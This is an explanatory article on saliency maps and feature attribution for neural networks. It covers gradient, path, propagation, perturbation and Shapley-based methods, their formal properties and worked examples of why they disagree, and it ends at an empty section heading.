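# Saliency maps and feature attribution: why explanations of neural networks are themselves hard to interpret

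## What is a saliency map, and what is it for?

A feature attribution is a list of scores, one for each part of an input, measuring how much that part contributed to one output of a machine-learning model. The parts can be the words of a review, the columns of a loan application or the pixels of a photograph. A saliency map shows the scores for a photograph as a heatmap laid over the picture, bright where the score is high. (Vision scientists use the same term for maps of where human eyes land first.) Since 2013 researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute such scores, mostly for neural networks, which people can build and train without understanding how they reach an answer.

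### Scores and gradients

A trained image classifier is a function that takes in numbers and outputs other numbers. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, the input is 150,528 numbers, the red, green and blue values of every pixel. The network multiplies these by its weights (numbers fixed by training), adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear step, and repeats this layer after layer. The output is one number for each class, called the class score, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. A network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, typically has 1,000 classes, including "greyhound" and "soup bowl".

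A last step usually turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of "greyhound" can rise while its score stays the same, if the scores of other breeds fall. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used raw scores when they generated artificial images typical of a class.

Now change one of the 150,528 input numbers very slightly and leave the rest alone. The greyhound score moves a little. The gradient is the rate of that movement, worked out for every input number: if raising one pixel's red value by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02, the gradient there is 2. In a linear model, which only multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up, the gradient is simply the list of weights, the same for every picture. A deep network has no such list. Its gradient differs from picture to picture, and gives only an approximation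 that holds close to the picture in question, I₀:

S_c(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w is the gradient of S_c at I₀

Here S_c(I) is the score of class c for image I, and b is a constant. Training uses the same calculus, but its gradient measures how the error changes with the weights. Software that can train a network can therefore compute the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels with little extra work, in a single backward pass.

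### Why having the weights is not enough

Anyone who has the file of weights can check every multiplication in this arithmetic, but Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that nobody they know can explain how such a network tells a cat from a dog, except by referring to the weights and operations. They think the difficulty lies in compressing the network into a short description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough never to lose. Nobody has found a comparably short recipe for Go, and recognising objects in photographs seems more like Go. Researchers cannot readily compress ImageNet networks below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people find the compressed versions no easier to understand. Such a model is a black box, in the sense that people cannot follow its workings even when they have the code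 and weights.

Lillicrap and Kording allowed that some future AI might understand what humans cannot. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) ran a small test of this in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. They gave GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI, the raw weights of small game-playing networks, and it named the game every time. Astra had written one of the networks itself, with only 815 of its 20,486 weights nonzero. Two language models independently turned that network back into a Python program that chose the same move in all 49,189 game states tested. Much less could be recovered from networks trained in the ordinary way. On three newly invented games, Astra worked out where things sit on the board, which a simple heatmap also shows a human, but mostly missed how the game works. So having the weights of a network trained in the usual way still falls short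 of understanding it, even when the network is small.

### One prediction at a time

Feature attribution has a more modest goal. It is local, meaning that it explains one output for one input, and post hoc, meaning that a separate method produces the explanation after training, for a model that was not designed to be explainable.

Christoph Molnar has a convenient picture in *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of his textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*. It shows a dog guarding a copy of the book. VGG-16, a widely used ImageNet network, classed the photograph as "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. Molnar then took the gradient of the greyhound score for each pixel and drew it as a map of the same size as the photograph. The bright areas cover the dog, which makes sense, and also some patches around the book, which is odd. (A different method, Grad-CAM, highlighted only the book.)

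A saliency map is specific to a class as well as to an image. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) used a photograph of a Labrador with an acoustic guitar, for which Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21. Their method, LIME, switches patches of the image off and observes how the output changes. It gave a different set of patches for each of the three answers, and the patches for "electric guitar" included the fretboard. The researchers found this reassuring because the top answer was wrong for an understandable reason.

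A saliency map is local, since it describes the model's response to a single input. A feature that matters a great deal to the model in general may not matter for that input, and vice versa, so a map for one picture of a greyhound shows very little about how the network treats greyhounds.

### What people hope to learn

The most common question is what the network "looked at", meaning which pixels made a difference to its output. Taken literally, the answer is always the whole picture, since every pixel enters the calculation.

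A more specific worry is that the network relies on the wrong features. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier to see if people would notice. They trained it on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier then labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Of 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, 10 trusted the classifier before seeing LIME's explanations and 3 did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

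This became a favourite example, but even here the map is open to dispute. *LIMEtree* (2020) revisits the husky photograph and casts doubt on the importance of its snow. If LIME switches off a snowy patch by painting it in its own average colour, the off-white tile still looks like snow, so the output may hardly change whatever the network relies on. The classifier's reliance on snow is not in doubt, because Ribeiro and colleagues had checked it on 60 further photographs before they drew the map. Most people who draw a saliency map don't already know what their network relies on.

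When a bank's model turns down a loan, the applicant may ask what to change. A list of scores for income, debts and years at the bank is a poor guide to that. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey from July 2026, reports that published applied papers have read a feature's score as the amount by which the prediction would change if the feature went up by one unit. No standard method supports that reading without strong extra assumptions. For example, suppose a model multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1, so that the output is 1. Two standard methods, comparing this with an input of two zeros, give each feature a score of one half, but setting either input to zero reduces the output from 1 to 0. A real applicant also cannot always change one feature alone, because age, years at the bank and account balance tend to move together. The effects of paying off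 a debt therefore depend on the world as well as the model.

Last, people want to know whether to trust the output. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a single prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. For a single prediction, they imagine a doctor whose software suggests flu, listing sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against. The doctor can check those reasons against her medical knowledge. For whole models, they compared two real classifiers that sort messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. One scored 94.0% on held-out messages and the other 88.6%, so the first looked better on accuracy. But on web pages about religion from elsewhere, the first scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%. LIME's explanations showed that the first relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message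 headers and have nothing to do with religion.

All of these uses depend on the explanation being right about the model. If the map of the husky classifier had wrongly highlighted the animal's ears, it would have made the students more confident in a bad system.

### Faithful or only plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the usual definitions of faithfulness and plausibility, either of which an explanation can have without the other. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

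A saliency map can look like a good explanation without showing what the network used to reach its answer. An edge detector, a simple program that marks abrupt changes in brightness, will produce a neat outline of a dog photographed against a plain, contrasting wall. That outline would look like a plausible reason for the answer "greyhound", even though the edge detector doesn't use the network at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared edge detector output with saliency maps on real photographs and found it strikingly similar to the maps from some popular methods. A map that highlights an object is therefore weak evidence about the network when the object already stands out in the image.

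Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge by eye whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning, because they would have to know the reasoning already, and then they would not need the explanation. They are also wary of judging faithfulness by how well users perform. They describe a hypothetical heatmap over text that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking maps and would make better decisions, even though every map misrepresented what drove the output. They worry most about a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and takes that explanation for the model's real grounds.

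Judging maps by their plausibility can also mislead researchers. The husky's map highlighted snow, which is an implausible reason to call an animal a wolf, and the map was useful because it revealed this flaw in the model. A researcher who kept only the methods whose maps looked sensible would discard the ones that expose bad models. Jacovi and Goldberg consider perfect faithfulness close to impossible for any explanation simpler than the model itself. They want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness, separately from how good the explanation looks.

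### How the methods multiplied

The gradient maps that Simonyan and colleagues published in December 2013 were among the first for deep networks. They credit a similar technique to a 2010 paper by Baehrens and colleagues. In November 2013, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, by Zeiler and Fergus, had presented another way to visualise what a network's layers respond to. This turned out to be nearly the same calculation as the gradient, differing only in one type of layer. Zeiler and Fergus also introduced occlusion, which means sliding a blank patch across the image and recording how the output changes.

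Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with large gradients to lie on the object, so they used the maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. Their error rate was 46.4%, which is respectable for a network trained on labels without boxes, though the winner's was 29.9%. But the contest measures how well a map locates the object, not how faithfully it shows what the network relied on. If a network recognised greyhounds by the racetrack, a perfectly faithful map would highlight the track instead of the dog and do badly.

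LIME followed in 2016, and Integrated Gradients, SHAP and Grad-CAM, now among the best-known methods, had all appeared by the end of 2017. Sarpong and Commey refer to dozens of methods. Of the 105 works they selected for their survey, 56 introduce a method and 20 evaluate or benchmark methods, with some counted in both groups. The survey does not try to be exhaustive, so these are not totals for the field. Nauta and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, covered explanation methods of every kind and found more than 300 papers that introduced one at major conferences over seven years. A third of those papers supported their method with anecdotal evidence alone, typically a few examples that look good, and one in five tested it with users.

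Saliency methods have multiplied partly because few could be ruled out. Classifiers are compared on test sets with known answers, which exposes the bad ones. Attributions can't be checked this way because nobody knows how much each pixel truly contributed to a greyhound score. Disagreement between methods doesn't rule any out either. Sarpong and Commey argue that when two methods give different scores for the same prediction, asking which is correct is usually the wrong question, because each rests on its own assumptions about what "mattered" means. Molnar ends his chapter by asking for no more new saliency methods and more scrutiny of how to evaluate them.

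In another of Molnar's examples, VGG-16 correctly classed a bowl of ramen as "soup bowl". One map highlighted the eggs, the meat and the area around the chopsticks, while another highlighted an egg and the upper part of the bowl. Molnar could not tell whether the network relied on eggs together with chopsticks, or on the shape of the bowl plus some ingredients, or whether one or both maps reflected the method more than the network. A heatmap is itself a grid of calculated numbers that someone still has to interpret.

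## How do the main methods compute their scores?

To interpret a heatmap, a reader has to know which calculation produced it, because a bright pixel means something different under each method. In the formulas below, f(x) is one output of the model, usually the score of one class, for an input x with features x₁, x₂ and so on. Several methods compare x with a baseline x′, a reference input that represents the absence of the features. For photographs, the baseline is often a black image.

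Each unit of a neural network, called a neuron, adds a constant, the bias, to the total of its weighted inputs. In many image networks the nonlinear step that follows is a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

The output is zero for all negative totals, so the gradient there is zero too. Several methods differ mainly in how they handle this range.

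### The gradient and two simple variants

The plain gradient method of Simonyan and colleagues uses the gradient itself as the score:

scoreᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

The gradient for a pixel measures how fast the output would change if that pixel changed very slightly. It does not directly measure the effect of larger changes, such as removing the pixel altogether.

In a linear model, the weight times the feature's value, wᵢxᵢ, is exactly what the feature adds to the output. Gradient times input carries this over to networks:

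scoreᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Gradient × input estimates how much a feature adds to the output, compared with a value of zero, by assuming that the slope at the current input holds all the way to zero. In a deep network it usually doesn't. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a single neuron that computes ReLU(x − 10). At x = 9.9 the output and the score are both 0. At x = 10.1 the output is only 0.1, but the score is 10.1. The method also always gives a score of zero to a feature whose value is zero. If black is coded as 0, a map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, *SmoothGrad*, 2017).

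SmoothGrad, the method in that paper, deals with the graininess of gradient maps, which tend to light up pixels scattered seemingly at random. It adds random noise to the photograph, computes the gradient, repeats this n times and takes the average:

scoreᵢ = (1/n) × Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the gradient taken at x + noiseₖ

Each pixel's score measures how sensitive the output is to that pixel on average, across many slightly noisy copies of the picture. Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies.

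SmoothGrad averages gradients because they fluctuate sharply over tiny distances. "SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" shows this with one photograph, changed in steps by an amount too small for a person to see. The network's answer stayed correct throughout, but the gradient for a single pixel swung widely. A gradient at one exact point may therefore be partly an accident of where the point lies. The researchers also inspected 200 images and judged the SmoothGrad maps more coherent than plain gradients. This is evidence that the maps are plausible, but the researchers acknowledged that they had no correct answers to compare them with. They also acknowledged that the scattered pixels in plain gradient maps might matter to the network, in which case smoothing would remove a true part of the explanation.

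According to Sarpong and Commey, averaging the gradients over enough noisy copies of the input gives the exact gradient of a different model, whose output is the original model's output averaged over the noise. This holds only if the gradients keep their signs when they are averaged. Many descriptions of SmoothGrad, including a formula in the same survey, take absolute values first, so the result is no longer the gradient of any smoothed model.

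### Integrated Gradients

Averaging over nearby points doesn't help if the function is flat for a long way around. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show the problem with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Suppose a function has one feature, x, and its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. If the input is x = 2 and the baseline is x = 0, the output differs by 1, and x must be responsible because it is the only feature. But the function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient is 0, and so is gradient times input. This is called saturation. It could happen with a photograph if the network's score for "greyhound" is already so close to its maximum that no small change to the dog's face affects it.

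Integrated Gradients, the solution in the same paper, collects gradients all the way from the baseline to the input:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα, with the gradient taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input. With a black baseline, the photograph gradually brightens to its normal level. In the example, the input at α is 2α. The gradient is 1 while 2α is below 1, which is the first half of the path, and 0 for the second half, so the average gradient is ½. Multiplying this by the input's total change of 2 gives a score of 1, which matches the rise in the output.

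As α increases, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all features, of each gradient times that feature's total change from baseline to input. Adding up this rate over the whole path gives the total change in output, so the scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′). Each score measures how much of that change came from one feature when all the features move from the baseline to the input together.

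Computers approximate the integral with a sum over a number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5% of it, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Users can check the approximation by comparing the sum of the scores with the change in output, and add steps if the two don't match. The scores can also be expressed as percentages of the prediction, which a plain gradient map doesn't support. For one molecule in a drug-screening network, the researchers reported that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% and all other pairs −3%.

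The choice of baseline remains with the user, and a different one can give different scores for the same prediction.

### Changing the backward pass

Another family of methods runs a signal backward through the network, as the gradient does, but changes the rules along the way. Deconvolution, the visualisation method from Zeiler and Fergus, and Guided Backpropagation change only what happens at a ReLU. When an ordinary gradient reaches a ReLU on its way back, it passes if the neuron's total was positive in the forward run, and becomes zero otherwise. Deconvolution ignores the forward run and passes the signal whenever the signal itself is positive. Guided Backpropagation applies both conditions. The results for four possible cases are:

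| Total in the forward run | Signal arriving from above | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| −1 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores from Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation have no simple formula in terms of f, which makes them harder to interpret than a gradient. Deconvolution was designed to reconstruct each layer's input from its output, so its scores roughly indicate which pattern in the image could have produced this output. Guided Backpropagation's scores roughly indicate which pixels would raise the output through active neurons, counting only signals that stay positive at every ReLU.

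Discarding negative signals gives clean pictures, but it can hide features that count against the answer. Sundararajan and colleagues use this small network:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the output is 1. Raising x₂ to 2 lowers the output to 0, so x₂ matters. Yet both methods give x₂ a score of zero for every input, because the signal that reaches it is never positive. Guided Backpropagation also has a more serious problem. Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps hardly change when random numbers replace the network's weights.

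Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works more like dividing up a bill. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the output f(x) and call it the relevance of the output neuron. Each neuron j then hands its relevance Rⱼ down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each of them put in:

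Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the activation of neuron i times the weight of its connection to j, and zⱼ is the total input to j, including its bias. Each neuron adds up the shares of the output it receives from the neurons above it and divides the sum among its own inputs in proportion to their contributions. This repeats down the network until the shares reach the pixels. A pixel's score is the total share it receives.

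Suppose a neuron with relevance 1 received 3 from one input and −2 from another. The total is 1, so it passes back relevance of 3 and −2. If the second input had contributed −2.99, the total would be only 0.01, and the neuron would pass back 300 and −299. To prevent such large values, the ε-rule adds a small number to the total, with the same sign. With ε = 0.1, the shares shrink to about 27.3 and −27.2, but they add up to only 0.09, so the rest of the relevance is lost. Biases also absorb some relevance. The αβ-rule instead divides relevance separately among positive and negative contributions, weighted by α and β, which the user chooses so that α + β = 1. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 ignores negative contributions entirely.

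Bach and colleagues define LRP by what must be conserved between layers, and they state that different rules with different results can meet this definition. People also mix rules within a network. For example, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applied LRP to tissue images, using the ε-rule in the final layer and the αβ-rule in the layers below it. A paper that reports "an LRP map" without naming the rules therefore leaves out part of the method.

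DeepLIFT is the method that Shrikumar and colleagues proposed as an answer to saturation. It first runs the baseline through the network and records the value of every neuron. Then it runs the real input and works with the differences, written Δ. For a weighted sum, the contribution of an input is its weight times its difference. For a ReLU, the so-called Rescale rule replaces the gradient with a ratio over the whole step:

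multiplier = Δoutput / Δinput

The multipliers combine through the layers as gradients do, and a feature's score is its final multiplier times xᵢ − x′ᵢ. In the saturation example, the ReLU's input changes by −2 (from 1 to −1) and its output changes by −1 (from 1 to 0), so its multiplier is ½. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, so the score is ½ × 2 = 1, the same as for Integrated Gradients but after a single backward pass. A DeepLIFT score measures how much of the difference from the baseline's output comes from a feature when that difference is traced back neuron by neuron.

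The Rescale rule can still give odd answers. If a network uses a ReLU to compute the smaller of two inputs, the rule assigns all the credit to the smaller one, although both are needed. Shrikumar and colleagues added another rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately and divides the credit between the two inputs.

These methods are more alike than their definitions suggest. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved when four gradient-based methods give equal or similar scores. In a ReLU network without biases, and with a baseline of zero, LRP with a negligible ε and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule both reduce to gradient times input. Integrated Gradients does too, because scaling the whole input up or down in such a network never switches a ReLU on or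 off, so the gradient stays the same along the path. Most real networks have biases, and in those the methods' scores differ.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM doesn't go all the way back to the pixels. It stops at the last convolutional layer, the last stage of an image network that still keeps track of where things are. This layer produces a stack of small grids, called feature maps, each of which records how strongly a learned pattern is present at each position. Grad-CAM combines them in two steps:

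wₖ = the average of ∂f/∂Aₖ over all positions in the grid

map = ReLU(Σₖ wₖAₖ)

Here Aₖ is the k-th feature map, and wₖ is its weight for the chosen class. Suppose there are two feature maps, with weights 0.5 and −0.2. A position where their values are 4 and 5 gets 2 − 1 = 1. A position where they are 1 and 5 gets 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the map doesn't show the net evidence against the class there. The resulting map shows the regions where the network found patterns that tend to raise the class's score.

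The software then stretches the grid over the photograph. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the grid typically has only 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 positions, according to *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026). Each position in a 7 by 7 grid covers 32 by 32 pixels. The smooth blobs in a Grad-CAM picture come from interpolating between these few values, so their edges give almost no information about the edges of the object. The paper gives the example of a dermatologist who needs to see whether the border of a mole is irregular. A blob over the whole mole doesn't show this. Earlier layers have finer grids, such as 56 by 56, but they respond to simpler things like edges and textures, and their maps are noisier.

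To recover the lost detail, Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the stretched map, pixel by pixel, with a Guided Backpropagation map. The fine lines in the result come from Guided Backpropagation, so the result shares that method's weaknesses. Score-CAM bases each feature map's weight on the class score the network gives when that map is used as a mask over the photograph. HiResCAM skips the averaging and multiplies each position by its own gradient, because averaging can light up places that did not raise the score.

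### Covering parts of the input: occlusion and LIME

The methods so far look inside the network. The remaining ones only need to run it on altered inputs. The simplest is occlusion, the sliding blank patch of Zeiler and Fergus. For a patch p, the score is the drop in output:

score of p = f(x) − f(x with p covered)

Occlusion scores a patch of the input by how much the network's output falls when that patch is covered. This requires one run of the network for each patch position.

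Occlusion underrates features that can replace each other. Take a network that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), with both inputs equal to 1, so that its output is 1. Setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1, because the other is enough on its own, so both features get a score of zero. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gives each of them ½. In a photograph of two greyhounds, covering one dog may make just as little difference. Occlusion overrates the features in the earlier example of a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Each gets a score of 1, so the scores add up to twice the output.

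LIME covers many patches at once, in random combinations. It first divides the image into patches of similar colour. A mask z records which patches are on (1) and which are off (0), and the software runs the network on the image for each mask. It then looks for a simple linear model that imitates the results:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + …

It chooses the numbers φ to make this total as small as possible:

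Σ over masks π(z) × (f(x with mask z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The weight π(z) makes images close to the original count for more, and the penalty Ω(g) favours explanations that use few patches. A patch's score is its φ, which is how much the patch's presence adds to the output of the simple model that best imitates the network near this image.

LIME's scores depend on the patches, weights and penalty chosen for the fit, as well as on the network. If the network responds to two patches only when they appear together, no linear model can represent this, and LIME will spread the effect over both in a way that depends on which masks it sampled.

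### SHAP and the Shapley value

SHAP has its origin in a problem from economics. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the proceeds of a joint project fairly among the participants when the contribution of each depends on who else takes part. The solution is to let the participants arrive one by one, record how much the proceeds rise at each arrival, and average over all possible orders. SHAP treats features as the participants and the model's output as the proceeds:

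φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S runs through all groups of features that do not include feature i, |S| is the size of the group, and d is the number of features. The last bracket is the change in output when feature i is added to the group. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The score is the average change in output when feature i becomes known, taken over every order in which the features could become known.

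For example, suppose a model returns the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). If x₁ changes from its baseline value first, the output stays at 0 until x₂ changes and raises it to 1, so x₂ gets the credit. In the other order, x₁ gets the credit. The Shapley value averages the two orders and gives each input ½. Integrated Gradients gives x₁ all the credit, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the straight path from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use this example, consider the choice between these answers a matter of taste. The two methods are closely related, and economists knew Integrated Gradients in 1974 as a cost-sharing rule named after Aumann and Shapley.

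The formula doesn't specify how to compute v(S), the output when only the features in S are known. A network can't run on part of an input, so the method has to replace the missing features. It can use a baseline or values from other examples in the data, and the scores depend on this choice.

Calculating Shapley values exactly also takes far too much computation. Each feature can be in or out, so d features make 2ᵈ groups. With 20 features, that is about a million runs of the model, and Sarpong and Commey regard more than 20 as generally infeasible. Dividing a photograph into just 50 patches gives over a quadrillion groups. SHAP software therefore approximates the values, for example by averaging over a random sample of the possible orders in which features can be added. But for an image of 100 by 100 pixels, a single order still takes 10,000 runs of the network.

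KernelSHAP, another approximation, is essentially LIME without the penalty and with a particular weight for each mask. It returns the exact Shapley values if it uses all possible masks, but a sample of masks gives only an estimate, which can vary between runs. For models made of decision trees, which are common for tabular data, TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to compute exact values quickly. Deep networks have no comparable fast, exact method, so versions such as DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP approximate the values using ideas from DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients.

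### Completeness, linearity and implementation invariance

Since nobody knows the correct scores for a real network, researchers have proposed properties that any reasonable method should have. They call these axioms. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the output and the output at the baseline:

Σᵢ φᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

This matters most when the output is itself a meaningful quantity. If a model sets an insurance premium, the customer can see how much age, address and other features each contribute to the difference from a reference premium.

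Linearity means that if a model's output is a weighted sum of two other models' outputs, a·f₁ + b·f₂, each feature's score should be the same weighted sum of its scores for f₁ and f₂. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives the example of an ensemble, a group of models that vote with different weights.

Implementation invariance means that two networks that give the same output for every possible input also get the same scores. Training can arrive at different weights that compute exactly the same function, and the explanation should not depend on which of them it happened to find. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the small network from above with a second one:

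f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks f and g always give the same output, because they could differ only when x₁ is below 1, and then both return 0. At the input (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives 1.5 and −0.5 for f but 2 and −1 for g. Both pairs add up to 1, as they should, and nothing in the networks' behaviour explains the difference.

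The paper reports a mismatch for LRP too, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats that neither method is invariant. For LRP, invariance depends on the rule. In ReLU networks, the basic rule is equivalent to gradient times input, which gives 3 and −1 for both f and g. Sarpong and Commey list DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule as invariant in one table and conditionally invariant in another, but the example above shows that it isn't invariant in general.

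The table below otherwise mostly follows their comparison. They also count Grad-CAM and LIME as linear, but Grad-CAM is linear only without its final ReLU, and LIME only without its penalty.

| Method | Completeness | Linearity | Implementation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | no | yes | yes |
| Gradient times input | only in special cases, such as linear models | yes | yes |
| SmoothGrad, with signs | no | yes | yes |
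| Integrated Gradients | yes | yes | yes |
| Deconvolution, Guided Backpropagation | no | no | no |
| LRP | except for what biases and ε absorb | depends on the rule | depends on the rule |
| DeepLIFT | yes | yes | no |
| Grad-CAM | no | no | no |
| Occlusion | no | yes | yes |
| LIME | no | only without the penalty | yes |
| SHAP, calculated exactly | yes | yes | yes |

Integrated Gradients and exact SHAP have all three properties but gave different scores to the smaller of two inputs, so the axioms don't determine a single correct method. Among methods that follow a single path from baseline to input, only Integrated Gradients is also symmetric, meaning that it gives identical scores to features with identical roles and values. Shapley values are symmetric too, but they average over many paths.

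A rule can easily satisfy completeness and still give misleading scores. Bach and colleagues construct one that divides the output in proportion to the size of each feature's contribution, ignoring its sign. If two features in a linear model contribute 3 and −2, for an output of 1, the rule gives them scores of 0.6 and 0.4. The scores correctly sum to 1, but the second feature now appears as evidence for the answer when it counted against it.

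### From scores to a picture

The scores then have to be turned into colours. Each pixel of a colour photograph has three scores, for red, green and blue, but the map usually shows one. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value of the three, while others add the scores up or average them. If a pixel's scores are 0.3, −0.3 and 0, the largest absolute value is 0.3 and the pixel looks important, but the sum and the average are both 0 and it looks unimportant.

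Keeping or discarding the signs of the scores also affects the map as a whole. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer maps for ImageNet photographs. They suggest that the sign there depends on the background, since brightening a white ball on a dark background makes it easier to recognise, while brightening a dark ball on a bright background makes it harder. In their handwritten digit data, the digits are always white on black, so a positive gradient does indicate support for the class. Signs can carry information in photographs too. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades eye disease from images of the retina, the edges of the lesions had positive scores and the insides had negative ones. They concluded that the network focuses on the boundary. Absolute values would have highlighted both the edges and the insides, suggesting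 that the network recognises lesions as a whole.

A few pixels often have far higher scores than the rest. If the brightest colour stands for the highest score, the map may be almost entirely black. The usual remedy is clipping, which gives all scores above some limit the same colour. Smilkov and colleagues set the limit at the 99th percentile. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, about 500 pixels then look equally important, even if some have scores many times higher than others.

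Most software also normalises the map, stretching the scores to fill a fixed range such as 0 to 1 or −1 to 1. Every map then uses the full range of colours, even if no pixel had much effect. Normalising also hides completeness, as Adebayo and colleagues note, because the viewer can no longer tell what the scores add up to. The viewer can still see where the scores are high within each picture, but not which of two pictures has the higher scores.

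Finally, some saliency maps mix the scores with the photograph. Sundararajan and colleagues displayed Integrated Gradients for ImageNet by scaling the brightness of each pixel by its score. Gradient times input does the mixing when it computes the scores, by multiplying each gradient by the pixel's value. In both cases, a sharp black-and-white edge in the photograph can appear as a sharp edge in the map, even if the gradients on either side of it are the same.

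## Why do methods disagree about the same prediction?

Take a fire alarm with two sensors that reports whichever reading is higher. As a model, it is f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂). The first sensor reads 2 and the second reads 1, so the output is 2. Anyone can see how this model works, but with a baseline of (0, 0) five common methods still give three different pairs of scores:

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | What the score measures |
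|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | how fast the output changes if this reading changes slightly |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 0 | how much this reading would add if the present slope held all the way from zero |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 | 0 | how much of the output comes from this reading as both readings rise together from zero |
| Occlusion | 1 | 0 | how far the output falls if this reading drops to zero |
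| Shapley value | 1.5 | 0.5 | how much this reading adds on average, over both orders in which the sensors could switch on |

All of these calculations are correct, but the gradient and occlusion scores match only by coincidence. The gradient is 1 because the output rises one for one with the first reading. The occlusion score is 1 because setting the first reading to zero lowers the output only from 2 to 1, since the output then depends on the second sensor. If the first sensor read 5, the gradient would still be 1, but the occlusion score would be 4.

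The methods also differ on whether the second sensor deserves any credit. The alarm would still show 2 without it, so a method that measures the effect of removing it gives it none. But if the second sensor switched on first, it would raise the output from 0 to 1, and the Shapley value gives it half of that increase. A technician can ignore the second sensor when asking why the alarm shows 2 right now, but not when asking whether that sensor is worth having as a backup.

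Suppose that yesterday's readings were 0 and 3, and the technician uses them as the baseline. The output has fallen from 3 to 2. Integrated Gradients moves both readings in a straight line from yesterday's values to today's. For the first three quarters of the way, the second reading is higher, and it falls by 1.5. For the last quarter, the first reading is higher, and it rises by 0.5. The scores are therefore 0.5 and −1.5. Shapley values happen to be the same here. Integrated Gradients gave the second sensor a score of zero with the old baseline, but now that sensor's score is negative and the larger of the two in size. The model and today's readings haven't changed. The scores differ because they now account for a fall in the alarm's output from 3 to 2, instead of a rise from 0 to 2.

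### Five hidden choices

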